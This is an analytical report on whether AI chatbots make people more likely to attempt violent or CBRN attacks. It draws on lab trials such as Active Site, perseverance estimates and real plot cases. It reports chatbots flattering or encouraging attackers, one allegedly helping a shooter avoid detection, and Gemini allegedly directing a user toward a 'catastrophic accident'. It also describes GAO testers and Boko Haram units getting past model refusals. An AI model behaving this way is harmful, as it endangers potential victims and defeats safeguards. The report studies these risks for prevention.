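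A model can also encourage someone without praising them, by taking a bad idea seriously. If a user proposes a plan that cannot work, the model may fill in the stages, draw up a timetable and suggest refinements. The plan then looks much more finished but still cannot work. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev measured something similar in mathematics, where an idea can be proved wrong. For *BrokenMath* (2025), they altered competition problems to make the statements false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may catch more of these errors.

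A novice with an elaborate but unworkable plan for a weapon may discover the flaw only by trying it, whereas a competent reader can find a flaw in a mathematical proof by checking it. A model that produces such plans would not raise the success rate of attacks, and might lower it by leading people to waste effort on methods that don't work, but it could still increase the number of people who start.

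### When AI makes a task look harder

The same tools can discourage people. Many novices probably underestimate the difficulty at first, as Zawahiri seems to have done, and an accurate answer would correct them. A novice can learn from a chatbot, without getting any technical detail, that trained teams with proper laboratories have struggled for years with a particular kind of weapon. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots that disagreed with participants made them less certain of their views. Koch also cites work suggesting that people can judge their own abilities better when explanations show them how their reasoning differs from the model's.

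Working out the details of something also tends to lower people's confidence that they understand it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a full explanation of how they work. Most people then lowered their ratings. A chatbot might have the same effect if it asked users to explain their own plans, but if it wrote the plans for them, they would skip the work that might have shown them how little they understood.

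The effect of refusals is harder to judge. A model that refuses to discuss a weapon withholds information and reminds the user that the subject is dangerous and perhaps monitored. That may be enough to deter people with a passing interest, just as having to carry a helmet deterred many motorcycle thieves in Germany. But a refusal does not show that the task is difficult. Some users may conclude that the model could tell them how to do it and that only the refusal is stopping them. If they then get around the refusal, they may put too much trust in the answer. Mentioning the practical obstacles in the refusal would give users less reason to think it is the only barrier, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would discourage them.

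### Warnings from AI companies

AI companies' public statements also affect how difficult people think an attack would be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In his essay, Amodei went further and estimated how much models raised the likelihood of success.

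Like the American warnings that Zawahiri noticed, these statements create an attention hazard, and they also name a product that anyone can use. If the models really can help, people may learn from a warning that they can do something they had not realized they could do. If the warning exaggerates, or readers take "we cannot rule it out" to mean "it works", they come to expect more help than the models can give, which is a false affordance. For example, a doubled chance of success sounds impressive to someone who does not know that the original chance was tiny.

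Companies still have good reasons to publish these warnings. Governments and outside researchers can't respond to a risk that companies keep to themselves, and firms that hid what their products could do would serve users poorly. Most of the warnings also describe new safeguards, so a would-be attacker learns that the model may refuse and that someone may be watching. The idea that AI could help with biological weapons is already so common in the news that another announcement probably reaches few people who haven't heard it. Any single warning probably has a small effect, though al-Qaeda's programme suggests that persuading even one determined reader would matter.

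Companies could still warn people about the danger but reduce the risk by describing the remaining obstacles just as prominently. For instance, when William Cohen warned about anthrax on television, he could have added that making it into a weapon takes specialists, equipment and a lot of time.

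## Why people give up on weapons projects, and what AI changes

Someone who starts work on a weapon because it looks easy will usually soon find out that it isn't. They can then try again, switch to something simpler or stop, and AI could affect which they choose.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that kept trying. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues reconstructed its weapons programmes in a 2012 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, partly by interviewing members in prison. Aum began work on biological weapons in 1990, soon after its candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election. It had plenty of money and several members with scientific training. Over the next few years it repeatedly tried to produce and release botulinum toxin and anthrax, and apparently killed nobody. Righetti, who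 draws on the Danzig study, mentions problems in both producing and spreading the agents. From 1993 Aum put more and more of its effort into sarin, a nerve agent. Its sarin attacks killed at least seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least twelve on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

Aum gave up on biological weapons but kept pursuing mass murder. Anyone counting only its biological attempts would have recorded repeated failures and might have thought the cult was becoming less dangerous.

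An organisation can keep going after failures that might stop a person working alone. Aum had a leader who demanded results, followers who had given up their ordinary lives for him, and chemists who could take over when the biologists got nowhere. Al-Qaeda replaced its first specialist when he disappointed Zawahiri, and its anthrax programme ended because of an invasion and an arrest, not because anyone gave up. A person working alone has only their own savings and patience. A chatbot might make up for some of this by suggesting why the last attempt failed and what to do next, but it might also tell them sooner that their method is hopeless. We can't tell whether good advice would have kept Aum working on biology for longer or led it to switch to sarin earlier.

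### How long would-be attackers keep going

Righetti's interviewees stressed that people's chances of succeeding at something difficult change as they fail, learn and try again. Over time they become more skilled, but they also become more likely to lose heart, run out of money or get arrested, and they may realize that a bomb would be much easier.

He therefore estimated a "perseverance rate", the share of would-be attackers still working after a given time, starting with people who put at least a month into making a biological weapon. His best guess is that the number still working halves each time the duration doubles. About 32% of the group would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. But the share lasting a year could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

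Some of the evidence comes from real plots, whose length the researcher Rose Hadshar estimated from public reports. Of 13 plots involving CBRN weapons, at least 46% lasted three months or more, and at least 23% lasted a year or more. Of 14 plots by lone actors, mostly with explosives, at least 67% lasted three months or more, but only about 7% lasted a year or more. These figures could be too low or too high. Many plots ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But someone who loses interest after five weeks will rarely come to anyone's attention, so the known cases probably include too many determined people.

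Righetti also used a survey of biosecurity specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. His main text gives their typical estimate as about 35% of people keeping going for three months and 5% for a year, while his appendix gives 50% and 8%. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. He acknowledges that these are very different from weapons projects, but there is little direct evidence to use instead.

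Forecasters in the survey also estimated what people could achieve if they kept going. For someone with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the median forecaster put the chance of recreating a known virus at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. These figures assume a working laboratory and no interference from the police, so the chance of a successful attack would be much lower. Individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

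Together, the two sets of estimates imply that a few very patient people account for most of the danger from novices. The table applies the estimates to 1,000 science graduates who each spend at least a month trying. This rough calculation ignores any success before three months and gives each person only the chance of success at the start of their time band.

| How long they last | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
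|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 680 | taken as 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| 6 to 12 months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 12 months or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |

The 160 people who last at least six months account for 87% of the roughly ten expected successes. Righetti's own, more careful calculation gives 85%, with 63% coming from people who last at least a year.

He concludes that AI would have to be very helpful to make much difference to novices. Few would-be attackers keep trying for longer than three to six months, so AI would have to make success feasible in that time.

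### A shorter task or a more patient attacker

AI could raise the number of successes by shortening the task, so that people finish before their patience runs out, or by making people more patient. Righetti illustrates the effect of a shorter task with invented numbers. Ten people will each spend a month on a weapon, and only two of them will go on for three months. A month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success. Three months allow three tries, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is

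*8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8*

If AI lets people fit all three tries into one month, everyone has a 50% chance, and the expected number rises to 5, even though people are no more patient than before.

If AI instead doesn't speed up the work at all, but keeps people's spirits up enough that all ten stay for three months, everyone again has a 50% chance and the expected number of successes is again 5. The same is true of the estimates in the table, where either halving the time every stage takes or doubling everyone's patience would raise the expected successes from about 10 to about 19.

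If the task gets shorter, the same 1,000 people put in the month's work that counts as an attempt, but more of them succeed. If people become more patient, more of them put in a month's work, so the number of attempts rises. More patient people also spend longer buying supplies and keeping secrets, which gives suppliers, relatives and the police more time to notice them, while a shorter task gives suppliers, relatives and the police less time.

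Greater patience also helps an attacker only if they use the extra months well. The forecasters' 7% estimate applies to people who have been learning for a year. Someone whose chatbot keeps patching an unworkable plan may work for a year and learn much less. AI could prolong attempts this way without giving any useful technical help, so a safeguard that blocks only dangerous information might not prevent this.

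Righetti notes that AI might increase motivation, but he leaves this out of his model. He also assumes that experts and novices are equally persistent, though he acknowledges that people with doctorates may try more often because they expect to succeed. If expecting to succeed keeps people going, a chatbot that makes a task look easier could affect how long people persist as well as whether they start.

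### What the Active Site trial recorded

The best evidence on how novices perform in a real laboratory comes from the Active Site trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports in full. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or gave them written procedures, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

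The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be chance. Active Site gives these success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
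| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant either, though the one for growing cells comes close. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (80% against 63%). When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They had planned the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

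AI made a more consistent difference to how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. More of the AI group also started the tasks. This is the trial's closest measure of whether AI gets people to start something, but participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so some of the extra starts may reflect better results on the earlier task. For the DNA task, people with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

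The trial recorded dropout and the number of tries people needed, which both relate to persistence. Thirteen people in the AI group and twelve in the internet group left early or missed too many sessions, about one in six in each group, so there is no sign that AI made people more or less likely to stay. Those who succeeded at growing cells typically needed three tries with AI and four without, and those who succeeded at measuring liquids needed five with AI and eight without. These figures don't measure whether people were willing to continue after failing. The published results for each step also combine those who failed with those who stopped trying.

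Participants also rated their effort and frustration. Average frustration fell from 5.1 in the first week to 4.1 in the last among those with AI, and from 5.1 to 4.5 among those without it. Effort fell a little in both groups. Individual ratings varied much more than these averages did, and Hong and colleagues regard the two groups as similar.

Between the second week and the eighth, the people who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. If would-be attackers react in the same way, expecting AI to help might do more to get them started than using it does to keep them going. But the disappointed participants kept attending, so we can't tell whether this disappointment would make anyone quit.

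Forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median forecast for completing all three core tasks was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without. Righetti's estimates of success after three, six and twelve months come from an earlier survey of similar people, who may also have overestimated novices.

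### Second tries at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), looked directly at what happened when people failed and tried again. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, who had never done this kind of work, to carry out a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

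On the first try, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. All six who failed tried again, which brought the totals to four with AI and three without. A final chemical test confirmed the result for only three of those four and two of those three. The second try helped the group without AI more, narrowing the gap from two people to one. With ten participants this could easily be luck, but it fits the idea that persistence can make up for some of what AI provides.

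The study can't show who would have given up on their own, because an expert advised participants when they got stuck and again before a second try. Someone working alone would have had nobody to ask at that point, or only a chatbot. Early versions of the study used a model with vision and speech, which gave people confident instructions to press red buttons on machines that had none.

Romero-Severson and colleagues take persistence into account when suggesting how large such a study should be. They suggest that the number of people using AI should be roughly one divided by the chance that an attacker quits after a failure. If an attacker has only a 1% chance of quitting each time, the study would need at least 100 people using AI. Such an attacker will try so often that even help that works 1% of the time is worth detecting.

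A simple formula shows why. If each try succeeds with probability *s*, and the person quits after each failure with probability *q*, then

*chance of eventual success = s ÷ (s + q − s × q)*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone with a 50% chance of quitting after each failure has about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. For someone with only a 1% chance of quitting after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding is about 50%. These figures are not realistic predictions, because the formula leaves out learning from failure, running out of money and getting caught. But they show how poor advice that is nearly harmless when given to someone who quits easily can be dangerous when given to someone who persists.

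### Newer models

The models in both studies are well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the Active Site trial for evidence on novices in the laboratory. It contrasts that trial with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and also more confident. Planning is mostly done on a computer, so a person may have weeks of encouraging progress before the first failure in a laboratory.

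Newer models may also cause fewer of those failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the participants' clumsiness was not the only problem. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but no laboratory study with novices has yet tested how much difference that makes. Someone working alone who gets a wrong answer loses materials, weeks of work and confidence, so better answers would remove one reason to quit.

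The forecasters who had seen the Active Site results expected only a small change if someone repeated the trial. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, because AI has tended to improve on biology tests faster than forecasters expected.

People can also overcome inexperience with practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of practice. Students learn basic laboratory skills every year. The low success rates in the Active Site trial come from people who had 156 hours in a laboratory, so they are much less reassuring about someone prepared to spend a year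 there.

### What paid volunteers can't show

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and gave them a timetable, a fully equipped laboratory and free materials. Over eight weeks, 84% of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. By contrast, Righetti's best guess is that half of the would-be attackers who last one month have stopped by the end of the second. The trial's high attendance reflects the pay and the timetable, and is very weak evidence of how long people would last without them.

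A would-be attacker spends their own money, has to find a place to work, risks prison and can't talk to friends about setbacks. Some will also have second thoughts about killing people. These pressures should make attackers quit sooner than study volunteers who grow harmless cells. But hatred or religious conviction may keep some attackers going long after a volunteer would have quit. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that researchers could use pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, though they warn that it might attract people who mainly want the money.

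Active Site also prohibited participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions. This kept the comparison between the groups fair, but it removed one of the clearest signs of persistence, which is whether people work unasked. The trial ended after eight weeks, so Active Site couldn't observe the people who matter most in Righetti's estimates, those still working after six months or a year.

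A study of persistence would need a project that is lawful, difficult and likely to go wrong several times, such as building a complicated electronic instrument from parts. Participants would work at home for at least six months, with a fixed budget they could keep if they stopped. Any pay would have to be the same whether or not they continued. Researchers would record the hours each person worked, how soon they tried again after a failure, how likely they thought they were to succeed, and when and why they gave up. They would also need to ask what people did next, since some may drop the project for an easier one, as Aum did.

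An experiment could separate the two effects of AI by giving one group of participants only technical answers from a chatbot, a second only encouragement, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the technical answers mattered most, people would finish the task sooner but wouldn't keep trying for longer. If encouragement mattered most, they would keep trying for longer but might not finish. The experiment wouldn't show how a person planning mass murder behaves, but it would replace guesses based on diets with a measurement of how AI affects persistence.

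Such a study would be slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running, according to a post for METR by Righetti, who co-authored the trial. A longer study would fall even further behind the newest models. Online course companies could run a quicker version by giving an AI tutor to a random half of the students on a hard course and recording who was still working on it six months later.

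## What actual attack plots show about chatbots turning intent into action

Some people who wanted to hurt others have used chatbots, and police, courts and journalists have published parts of what they typed. These records can show what the AI supplied, but it is much harder to tell whether the person would have attacked without it.

To judge whether a chatbot turned intent into action, it helps to know when the person first intended to attack, when they began discussing it with the chatbot, what they got from it, and whether they could easily have got the same thing elsewhere. The clearest evidence that AI caused an attempt would be a case in which someone wanted to attack, gave up the idea as too difficult, asked a chatbot about it, and then began preparing. If the person had already bought a weapon before consulting a chatbot, AI may have improved the attack or kept them going, but it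 did not get them started. Encouragement or an orderly plan could affect someone's decision to go ahead, while a technical answer that any search engine would have found probably changed little.

### How researchers collect the cases

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyse twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the plotters. They concentrate on Europe and North America and on help with preparing an attack, leaving aside the many extremists who use AI only for propaganda. By their count, at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in those regions have involved generative AI since the beginning of 2025.

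In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning", but most of the details remain secret. We can therefore know that a plot involved AI without knowing what the AI contributed.

Renard and his colleagues chose plots that involved chatbots, so their collection has no comparison group. It leaves out plotters who didn't use AI and people who discussed violence with a chatbot but never acted. The twelve plots can illustrate the kinds of help people get, but they can't show whether using a chatbot makes anyone more likely to start plotting an attack.

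A broader count has the same limitation. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, knows of more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths, according to *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz, November 2026), a Czech news report. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, and its part in a case can be very small. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW, reports that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. Neither use would have made it easier to start a fire.

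### Attackers who already had the means

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special-forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured several other people. Investigators found that he had used ChatGPT to seek guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. His questions were practical, and he seems to have already decided to act. He also had far more experience with weapons than most attackers, and could have searched the web instead. ChatGPT may have saved him time, but nothing made public suggests that he had thought the attack was too hard for him.

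Guy Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, also asked a chatbot about explosives. The bombing killed him and injured four people. According to the federal complaint against his alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, the two men shared an extreme hostility to human reproduction, and Park sent Bartkus large quantities of bomb-making material. Park also stayed at his house for about two weeks that winter, and they experimented together. Bartkus questioned the chatbot three days before Park arrived. It is hard to argue that the chatbot persuaded him the project was feasible when he had a supplier and a collaborator who shared his beliefs.

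An organisation backed the group accused of the November 2025 explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the charge sheet that Indian investigators filed in May. The investigators reportedly said that the main accused had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. YouTube was an obvious substitute for ChatGPT. The device that exploded was in a car, so his questions may have been about a different weapon.

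As far as the public evidence shows, AI did not prompt anyone in these cases to start planning an attack. The evidence is weaker on whether it kept them from giving up. A bomb-maker who gets a quick answer may be less likely to quit, but investigators rarely publish evidence of how close a person came to stopping.

### Months of conversation

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and intended to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the fantasy they allegedly shared, in which Chail was a villain from *Star Wars* and Sarai was an angel he would rejoin after death.

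Chail had his plan before he began talking to Sarai. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre by British troops at Amritsar, and earlier in 2021 he had applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. He joined Replika only in December. The judge who sentenced him to nine years in custody found that his homicidal thoughts began before he became psychotic. Sarai therefore can't have given him the idea, and he did not need technical help to use a crossbow. The chatbot may still have mattered in the last weeks, when a friend might have tried to talk him out of it or called the police.

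Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, once wrote that he knew of no other case worldwide where a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack. By December 2025, GNET could cite a growing number of such cases.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three female classmates in Pirkkala, Finland. ASIS International reports that he had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. A knife attack needs so little preparation that the chatbot can't have removed much of a technical barrier, but it may have helped him turn a grievance into something that felt like a serious project. The months of planning might also show that he was hesitating, in which case the conversations could have delayed the attack as easily as caused it. He may also have turned to the chatbot because he already hated girls.

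The school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026 left eight people dead. The teenage attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, which draws on a Mother Jones investigation. In December, ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) described a new court filing that quotes the chat logs and says ChatGPT also helped the attacker avoid detection. If that is right, ChatGPT gave practical help over a long period to someone who had not yet acted and may still have been deciding whether to.

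Novinky.cz reports that OpenAI blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting but did not alert the police. The block did not prevent the attack, perhaps because the attacker was already committed by then or because the earlier conversations had already had their effect. To tell which, we would need to know what the attacker wanted and believed before the first conversation about violence.

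One person who works on online safety, interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), said that some chatbots designed to be supportive had led users to carry out attacks by responding to a stated plan with something like "Follow your dreams". This account is second-hand, and the interviewee did not explain how anyone had established that the chatbots' responses caused the attacks. But it is consistent with the experiments in which flattering models made people surer of themselves.

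### A case in which the idea may have come from the chatbot

The public case closest to AI creating an attacker is that of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, whose father sued Google in March 2026 over its chatbot, Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) summarizes the lawsuit's account. Gavalas first used Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. In August 2025 he began talking to the voice version, which allegedly played his wife and told him that federal agents were watching him.

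The father's lawsuit alleges that in September Gemini sent his son, Gavalas, on a 90-minute drive to a place near Miami International Airport to cause a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). Gavalas left when the truck he was waiting for never arrived, and killed himself a few days later. These are one side's allegations, and the chat logs may contain things that the father's lawyers chose not to quote.

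If the allegations are true, Gavalas had no wish to attack anyone before he used the chatbot, which makes his case important as evidence of a different process from the one Amodei fears. Amodei's "disturbed loner" already wants to kill but lacks the ability, whereas Gavalas allegedly acquired a reason to kill from the chatbot, as part of a delusion, and perceived difficulty played little part. The lawsuit describes a descent of four days, so his mission would not count as an attempt by the two-week or one-month standards, and a dataset of long weapons projects would miss people like him.

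No public case appears to show someone who had abandoned an attack, or thought it impossible, changing their mind after using a chatbot. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people seldom write down attacks they have decided against. Prosecutors also have to prove that a defendant intended to attack, but they don't need to show that the defendant once thought it was too hard. Full chat logs might show the change if the person began by telling the chatbot why their idea would never work.

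### What former Boko Haram members described

An established armed group is already violent, but it can still mount more attacks if a chatbot makes each one easier to carry out. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she writes that they said they had begun using AI years earlier.

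HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a summary of the findings, reports that both of the movement's main factions had set up special units to use AI. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025 and brought them laptops. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. The units asked chatbots about weapons and tactics before attacks, and about what had gone wrong afterwards. When a chatbot refused, trained users found ways round the refusal or switched accounts. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions to a commander or the AI unit, so the factions were not using AI to let more of their members plan attacks.

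A former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60. The fighter said the group had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. If a group can split 200 men into ten attacks, it could attempt far more attacks without recruiting anyone. The fighter did not say that the group attacked more often afterward, but the example shows how efficiency could affect the number of attempts as well as their success rate.

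AI also changed how the fighters thought about risk. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of them as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Fear of blowing themselves up helps deter people from making bombs, so a belief that AI prevents mistakes could encourage them to try. That belief can also be badly wrong. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to learn how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

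Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Her evidence is what former members remember and believe, and they may give AI too much credit because it arrived at the same time as better tactics. Some said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but its use of AI has remained conventional. Even so, the accounts of 27 people from both factions are much better evidence of regular use than propaganda posts, the main source for most earlier work.

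### The Government Accountability Office test

In spring 2026, investigators for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for serious attacks, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered the safeguards on every platform but got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans by doing their own research, watching the sites and interviewing experts.

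The information in the plans was not new. GAO says the platforms contributed by assembling it within hours, which would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The investigators did not give a second team the same task without AI, so "weeks or months" is a judgement rather than a measurement. The investigators were also paid, had a clear assignment, and did not go beyond planning.

Faster planning would shorten some attacks far more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bombing takes eight weeks to plan and four to prepare, and that AI cuts the planning to a day. The total time falls by about two-thirds. For a knife attack that someone could plan in an afternoon, AI would save a few hours at most. For a biological weapon that takes eight weeks to plan and a year of laboratory work, the same cut in planning would shorten the project by only about an eighth. By this reasoning, faster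 planning should attract people mainly to moderately difficult attacks, and many of those people might otherwise have used a knife or a car.

Tech Against Terrorism tested more models with simpler questions. It sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and got usable information in response to 32% of the requests, DW reports. Models without safety controls complied with almost every request, according to Tech Against Terrorism. Another campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concluded from its own tests that a few minutes with a chatbot can be enough to turn a vague urge into a plan that someone could act on, ASIS International reports. The tests support the claim that chatbots can help produce such a plan. But the researchers had no violent impulses, so the tests can't show that having a plan brings anyone closer to acting on such an impulse.

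### Efficiency without new capability

In May 2026, three security researchers at Coventry University argued that there is little evidence AI has changed what terrorists are able to do. They accept that it makes some terrorist work faster and cheaper, especially propaganda and research on targets, and that it may lower some barriers to entry. But published examples show people doing familiar things more efficiently, and the more frightening predictions mostly rest on scenarios that nobody has observed.

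The Coventry researchers' explanation is that terrorists look for tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that a small Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking would expire, worked well in bombs. Terrorists have often adapted ordinary products in this way, but have rarely worked at the frontier of science. The researchers also doubt that chatbots will radicalise people in large numbers, because people resist persuasion and usually enter extremism through other people. They note that President Obama warned in 2009 of terrorists attacking with a few keystrokes, but no one has since been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist group with confidence. Computers and hacking tools became far easier to get in those years, so in this case lower barriers did not bring the expected attempts.

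Other analysts reach similar conclusions. CSIS expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and notes that many untrained attackers fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, none of which AI can eliminate. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of the Islamic State's use of technology, Broekaert and Clarke judge that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse. They point out that the group's car bombs deteriorated towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died, and written instructions could not replace them.

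The Coventry researchers mention an observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Two months later, Juelich published interviews in which former members of both Boko Haram factions described using it before, during and after operations. The interviews suggest that terrorists use AI more widely than that observation implied. They do not refute the sceptics' main claim, because better planning and larger explosions improve on what Boko Haram was already doing.

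A more basic difficulty is that an attacker's capability affects the success rate, while efficiency lowers the effort an attempt takes. In the rational-choice formula, less effort means an attack seems worthwhile to more people. Even if the sceptics are right that AI has added no new capability, it could still lead to more attempts by making planning more efficient. Broekaert and Clarke allow for something like this when they say that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time, and that anything that makes planning easier is especially useful to people who attack in a group's name without its direct help.

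How much this matters depends on whether effort was what held people back. For most terrorist attacks it probably was not, because anyone willing to use a vehicle or a knife could already attack with hardly any planning. This supports the sceptics, but their argument is weaker for someone who sees no point in a simple attack and had been put off a bigger one by the several weeks of dull research it required.

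### The people who would have done nothing

Some attackers who used AI would have carried out the same attack without it, some would have attacked in another way, and the rest would not have attacked at all. Only the last group adds to the number of attackers, and a case file seldom contains enough to identify its members, because no one can observe what a person would have done without chatbots.

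No case file proves that AI turned someone into an attacker, but the files would look much the same if it had done so several times. Suppose ten people in the dataset had held grudges for years and would never have acted on them without AI. Once they acted, investigators would find the grudges, the extremist videos and the earlier threats, and would reasonably conclude that the intent was long-standing. Millions of people hold grudges without acting on them, so an old motive does not show that someone would have attacked without AI.

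The same uncertainty means that investigators who find a chatbot's encouragement in an attacker's logs may conclude that it was decisive, when the attacker would have found encouragement in a forum anyway. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes Dass as saying that lone actors now go to ChatGPT for support they used to get from "virtual planners", members of terrorist groups who coached strangers over social media. The chatbot is a substitute for people who would have found such a planner. But there were few virtual planners, and they had to find each recruit or wait for one to get in touch, whereas anyone can open a chatbot.

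Case files also leave out everyone whom a chatbot discouraged. Someone who asks about an attack, then drops the idea after learning how hard it is or receiving a sympathetic answer, will not appear in a court record. If there are many such people, AI could reduce the total number of attempts even though it contributed to every plot in the ICCT collection.

### Why AI-related plots will increase anyway

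As more people use chatbots, more attackers will use them too, just as they came to use search engines and smartphones. So the number of plots involving AI would rise even if AI had no effect on anyone's decision to attack.

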